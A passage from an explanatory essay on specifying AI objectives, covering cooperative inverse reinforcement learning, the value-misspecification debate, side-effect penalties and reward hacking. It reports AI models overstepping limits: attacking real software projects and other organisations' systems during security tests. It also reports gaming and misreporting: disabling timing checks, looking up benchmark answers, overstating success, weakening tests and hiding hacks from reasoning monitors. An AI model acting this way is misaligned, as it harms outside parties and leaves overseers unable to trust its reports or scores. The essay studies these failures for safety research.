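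Changing what the operator wants may also be easier than satisfying her. If the machine can persuade her to want less, it can meet her wishes fully and give itself a high rating. Designers can't simply forbid it to influence her, because every question it asks will influence her in some way.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Russell, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues respond to these difficulties by making the human a participant. They model a human and a robot as players in a game with a shared score, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences at the start, so the robot has to infer them from what she does, and she has a reason to act in ways that reveal them.

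An example adapted from Russell shows the effect. Harriet values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51. She first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, but the robot would take this as a request for staples and make 90, worth $45.90. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50 in total. Her own two items are then worth two cents less than two staples, but the robot's are worth $4.10 more.

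The robot's uncertainty also gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose it is considering an action that it thinks equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to Harriet. The average value of going ahead is 0. If it lets her decide, and she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the average is 5.

The main weakness is that this reason fades as the robot becomes confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 on average. Letting Harriet decide is worth 9.9 if she never makes mistakes, but only 9.4 if she makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, so the robot will overrule her. This is fine if its confidence is justified, but that confidence depends on assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour, which somebody has to supply. If a recommendation system is built on the assumption that people always choose what is best for them, it will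 treat staying up until four in the morning as a viewer's preference, and more such nights will make it more confident. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned everything it can from people, it has no reason to keep deferring to them, even if it learned by a faulty rule.

The 2016 model also rules out two of Soares's cases by assumption. Both players can see the true state of the world, so the robot can't hide what happened to the friend. Harriet's preferences are fixed, so the robot can't change them.

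Finally, some instructions depend on things the operators have not yet worked out. "Cure cancer and then await instruction" is fairly concrete, but "do what I would want if I had more knowledge" requires the machine to predict how people's moral views would develop. Soares warns that a powerful search for arguments people would accept might find some that are invalid but almost irresistible. People couldn't reliably label such an argument invalid, because it might convince them.

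### Wouldn't an intelligent machine know what we meant?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom had made the problem look much harder than it is. In his review of the book, quoted at length in *Superintelligence 20*, he objected to the comparison with vision because computer vision is a central problem of AI, and Bostrom takes for granted that a superintelligence will have solved it. Davis thought understanding ordinary human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that Bostrom's superintelligence would need this understanding anyway, since it is supposed to be a master manipulator and people distrust anyone who seems amoral. He could not see what technical difficulty there would be in getting a machine that understands our morality to follow it.

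He proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate them, and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He offered this only as a minimal standard that would stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving us. He also thought it dangerous to let a machine search for a better morality than ours, because it might decide that we deserved to be replaced. A participant in the reading group objected that the machine could rewrite the biographies it consulted. Another answered that designers could make the goal refer to the people themselves rather than their biographies, although the diamond example shows that this is not trivial either.

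Soares argues that a machine could understand what its designers intended and still pursue something else, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Yudkowsky made a similar point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that an accurate model of reality does not by itself determine what a machine aims for. Davis is right that a capable machine would have the relevant knowledge, but he doesn't explain how designers would connect that knowledge to its choices.

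Language models revived the dispute. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what users meant. He concluded that specifying human values had proved easier than Soares, Yudkowsky and others at their institute, MIRI, had predicted. He cited Soares's statement that extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and a 2017 talk in which Soares described the sorcerer's apprentice's broom, which causes a flood, as a fairly realistic picture of AI.

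Soares and Yudkowsky replied that they had never expected understanding human values to be the hard part. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because it is harder to give a machine a complicated goal than a simple one.

Barnett answered that he had never attributed the other view to them, and that specifying values is different from getting a machine to understand them. A machine might understand our values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. To specify our values, people need a function they can consult that judges how good a described outcome is. He thought GPT-4 came close to providing one, at about the level of an ordinary person. He agreed that getting a machine to care about that function was a separate problem.

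The earlier texts give each side some support. Soares defended his reading by citing a sentence in his abstract about machines that understand their designers' intentions without acting on them, but that sentence comes from the 2016 revision. In the original abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, he warned that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which is closer to Barnett's account. But the 2015 introduction already includes the contraceptive analogy, so Soares did not invent the distinction between understanding intentions and acting on them afterwards. Bostrom had also drawn it, in his example of the smiles. Much of his chapter on value loading is nevertheless about how programmers could represent something like happiness at all. Language models have made a large difference to that problem, because they acquired a usable grasp of such concepts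 well before becoming too powerful to correct, which is the stage that motivational scaffolding was supposed to reach. Soares's worry about a machine that asks about wind before brains also looks weaker now.

It is less clear how far GPT-4's judgements could be trusted. In his reply to Barnett, Soares said that the hard part is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful machine optimises for them, rather than knowing what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre. If a planner searches millions of plans for the one GPT-4 scores highest, it may well choose a plan that GPT-4 has badly misjudged. Good answers to ordinary questions are little evidence of how often this would happen. Barnett considered it unreasonable to demand moral judgement better than a human's, but a human who had to score all those plans would have the same weakness.

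A year later, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his main point. Around 2015, he wrote, many people expected a general AI to follow its goal rigidly to an extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This claim is about behaviour, so the reply that understanding was never the hard part doesn't address it. The behaviour is evidence against the idea of AI as a literal-minded genie. But the objective that matters here is the one used to train the model, rather than the instruction a user types. Developers trained the model to follow instructions using people's ratings of its answers as a proxy, and that proxy can still be wrong.

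### A test from 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a cybersecurity test when Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. They took the model's summary of its work and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it about the attack. With about four additions, it usually answered that attacking would be harmful and outside its instructions, but when it continued the task it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When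 they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

This supports Soares and Yudkowsky's point that a machine can give the right judgement and still not act on it. It doesn't show that the models weighed the harm and disregarded it, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacks included explicit reasoning about harm, so in many cases the models may not have considered it. The experiment doesn't refute Barnett either, since Mythos 5 gave the right answer when people asked it the question with enough evidence. With less evidence, it often told them that the maintainer was simulated and gave bad reasons.

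All of these were simulated cybersecurity tasks, and the size of the gap depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. The researchers suspect that training favoured finishing the task, but they didn't have the information about the training to confirm it. If the training objective rewarded completed tasks regardless of how the model completed them, this was an outer alignment failure. If the objective was sound but the model failed to apply what it had learned from answering questions when it worked on long tasks, this was an inner alignment failure.

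## Side effects and reward hacking as machine-learning problems: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Bostrom and Soares wrote mainly about machines that did not exist yet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argues that wrong objectives are also a practical problem for people training ordinary systems. It treats the problem as one of accidents, meaning cases where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system does something harmful and unexpected instead.

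"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that accidents can be discussed without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can lead to imprecise speculation. It focuses instead on problems that researchers could immediately study in experiments. It still expects these problems to grow as AI systems become more autonomous. A program that only makes recommendations to a person can do limited harm, but one that runs an industrial process may do harm that people can't correct.

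"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, two of which, negative side effects and reward hacking, come from a wrong objective. A system with such an objective would do harm even if it learned perfectly from unlimited data, because the harmful behaviour scores best. A side effect damages something the objective leaves out, while reward hacking exploits a flaw in how the objective measures success. The other three problems are overseeing a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, keeping it from dangerous experiments while it learns, and making it reliable in conditions unlike its training.

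### The box and the vase

Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock over the vase. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and the designers can't list every kind of damage.

Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects. They thought such a penalty might carry over from task to task, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot do different jobs but neither should knock over furniture. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

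The simplest penalty is the distance d(s_i, s_0) between the present state of the world, s_i, and the starting state, s_0. The robot maximises its task reward minus a weight times this distance. Suppose moving the box earns a task reward of 10, and going around the vase reduces that reward by 1. Moving the box counts as 2 units of change, and breaking the vase adds 3 more.

| Weight on change | Break the vase | Go around it | Do nothing |
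|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | −20 | −3 | 0 |

If the penalty's weight is too low, the robot breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the robot does nothing, because moving the box is itself a change. Worse, as Amodei and colleagues point out, the penalty also covers changes the robot didn't cause. When someone moves a chair, the distance from the starting state grows, so the robot has a reason to put the chair back or to stop the person from moving it.

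A better penalty compares the future the robot's actions lead to with the future if it did nothing. The person moves the chair in both futures, so the robot isn't penalized for allowing it. But doing nothing can also cause harm. A robot carrying a heavy box may drop it when it stops acting. The damaged floor then becomes the baseline, and the robot could even lose points for setting the box down gently. If designers have a slow but safe way of doing the task, they could use that as the baseline instead.

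Both penalties also depend on how designers describe the world. A spinning fan is always changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot for being in a position to cause harm, whether or not it does so. For example, they would prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One measure of an agent's potential influence on its environment is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between the agent's possible actions and the state that follows. If each of n actions reliably leads to a different state, empowerment is log₂ n bits.

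Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, rather than how much its actions matter. An agent that can choose whether to press a button that cuts power to a million homes has two options, so its empowerment is one bit. If it could instead light any one of eight small lamps, its empowerment would be three bits. Penalising empowerment could also lead a robot to break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

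Later researchers fixed some of these faults, mostly in small simulated worlds. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. The agent then receives a larger penalty for breaking a vase than for moving a chair, because nobody can undo the break. Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised changes in an agent's ability to pursue other goals. In 2020 their method reduced side effects in SafeLife, a game full of changing patterns, although nobody had told the agent which patterns to leave alone.

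Language models have since caused harm outside their tasks, much as the robot does when it knocks over the vase. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret information from a practice target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits. Anthropic found that the models were reckless, meaning that they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

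The comparison is limited because the robot's reward is known to omit the vase, whereas Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in its training. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

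Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

### Six sources of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no messes. It could earn this reward by cleaning the office or by closing its eyes. If it earned reward for each mess it cleaned up, it might make new messes to clean. The paper lists six sources of such behaviour.

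The robot that closes its eyes has a **partially observed goal**. Its designers want a clean office but can reward it only for what its sensors detect. In theory, there is always a reward based on the robot's actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it is often too complicated to use.

Complicated systems give an agent more chances to find a fault, because long programs have more bugs than short ones and some of those bugs may affect the reward. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside a Super Mario game.

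**Abstract rewards** depend on concepts such as cleanliness, which designers may need a neural network to recognise. Such networks can badly misjudge unusual inputs. If some arrangement of objects happens to get an extremely high cleanliness score, a cleaning robot may produce that arrangement instead of cleaning.

**Goodhart's law**, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, applies when a proxy matches the designers' intent only under ordinary conditions. A cleaning robot usually uses more bleach when it cleans more. If its designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

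**Feedback loops** can make a small error grow. If a website shows popular advertisements in larger type, an advertisement that gets a few extra clicks by chance becomes more prominent and gets still more, until its click count is a poor measure of how useful it is. Amodei and colleagues treat this as a special case of Goodhart's law.

The last source of reward hacking is **environmental embedding**. Something physical has to calculate the reward, and an agent may be able to tamper with it. A program that plays a board game, for example, could alter the sensor that counts the score. Researchers call this wireheading. Designers can't prevent wireheading just by writing a better objective, because the agent can replace whatever calculates the reward. If a person gives the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

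Amodei and colleagues also give Bird and Layzell's evolved radio as an example. If a test checks only for a regular signal, a circuit can pass by receiving that signal instead of producing it.

Amodei and colleagues argue that these cases have general causes, such as partially observed goals, that make it hard for any designer to choose the right objective. Research on those causes may therefore help with many tasks at once, even if each case looks like one designer's unrelated mistake. They accept that designers can often correct such mistakes in simple systems. For example, a company that notices a feedback loop in its advertising may lose only some revenue before fixing it. But they expect hacking to become more severe with more complicated rewards and with agents that act over longer periods.

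### Proposed remedies

Amodei and colleagues suggest ten preliminary remedies, one of which is to cap the reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for cleaning properly, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering a bug that gives it a million. Trying to trigger the bug is worth 1,000 on average, so the robot will try. With a cap of 10, trying is worth only 0.01. But the cap does not stop the robot from closing its eyes, because doing so can still earn the full 10.

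Combining several rewards can help if the agent can't inflate all of them. Suppose a camera, a dust sensor and a visitor each give a robot 10 points for honest cleaning. If the robot neglects the cleaning and tampers with the camera to get 100 points, the other two give it 0. Its average rises from 10 to 33, but its lowest score falls to 0. Using the lowest score therefore removes the incentive to tamper with the camera, unless one trick, such as hiding the dirt under a rug, inflates all three scores.

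Designers could also make the reward an agent, which would search for cases that score well but that people would rate badly. This agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks. Developers of coding models already have difficulty with this. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a MIRI review, Rogero (2026) reports that hacking becomes more common as coding agents outgrow the systems that check their work.

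Another proposal is a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. If the agent exploits it, an alarm goes off and the designers stop the agent. Amodei and colleagues warn that a capable agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. Models can already recognise some tests. Rogero cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answers online. It recovered them in two runs and failed in sixteen others.

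### Reward hacking in language models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives them programming and research tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) includes several examples from OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code retrieved and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already calculated. The code also disabled a step needed to time the work properly, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. This is close to environmental embedding, because the model could interfere with the program that scored it.

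METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 hacked in every run of one of these. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. The true rates may be higher, because when METR compared its two detection methods on another model, each missed hacks that the other found.

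These findings partly support both sides of the argument about designers' mistakes. Hiding the scoring function may prevent many hacks, so the design of each task matters. But METR saw similar behaviour in models from several developers, who all had commercial reasons to stop it.

The old explanation that machines don't know what their designers want also no longer fits well. METR showed o3 its own plan for the fast program and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 said no every time, although it reliably defended its hacks on some other tasks. METR also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each wording. o3 planned a hack in 16 runs with the original wording, 19 when told to use only methods the designer probably intended, and 14 when told not to reward hack. With so few runs, the differences may be chance, but none of the instructions came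 close to stopping the hacking.

The models received no reward for high scores in these tests. METR takes their behaviour as evidence that cheating had earned them reward in training and they carried the habit over to similar tasks. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research told o3 what people wanted and what its grader would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that training rewards models for high scores rather than for really helping people.

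Newer models still engage in reward hacking. The software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that the model had looked up a known solution in 63 per cent of its successes. Rogero also cites the research group Transluce, which analysed coding sessions with real users and found that models often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2 per cent of sessions as severe.

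It is less clear whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The ImpossibleBench study also found that they generally do, except for Claude models, but the SpecBench study found that more capable models hacked less.

Learning to reward hack may also lead to other misbehaviour. Rogero reports that in a study Anthropic published in November 2025, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Other researchers repeated the work with open models and saw consistent hacking, but only sometimes saw the wider misbehaviour.

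Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is allowed. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so it doesn't learn to defy them. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody fully understands why it works.

Developers could instead penalise every hack they detect, but METR warns that this may teach models to hide their hacks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the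 solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those features are a fair measure of hacking, the model made about four times as many unmentioned hacks at the end of the run as at the start.

This was one small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the misapplied penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking.

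METR recommends using a monitor to find hacks, then fixing the scoring program rather than punishing the model. Rogero finds general agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces hacking. But models often look for another way to cheat when developers block one. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests. Their reward hacking had serious side effects for organisations outside the task.
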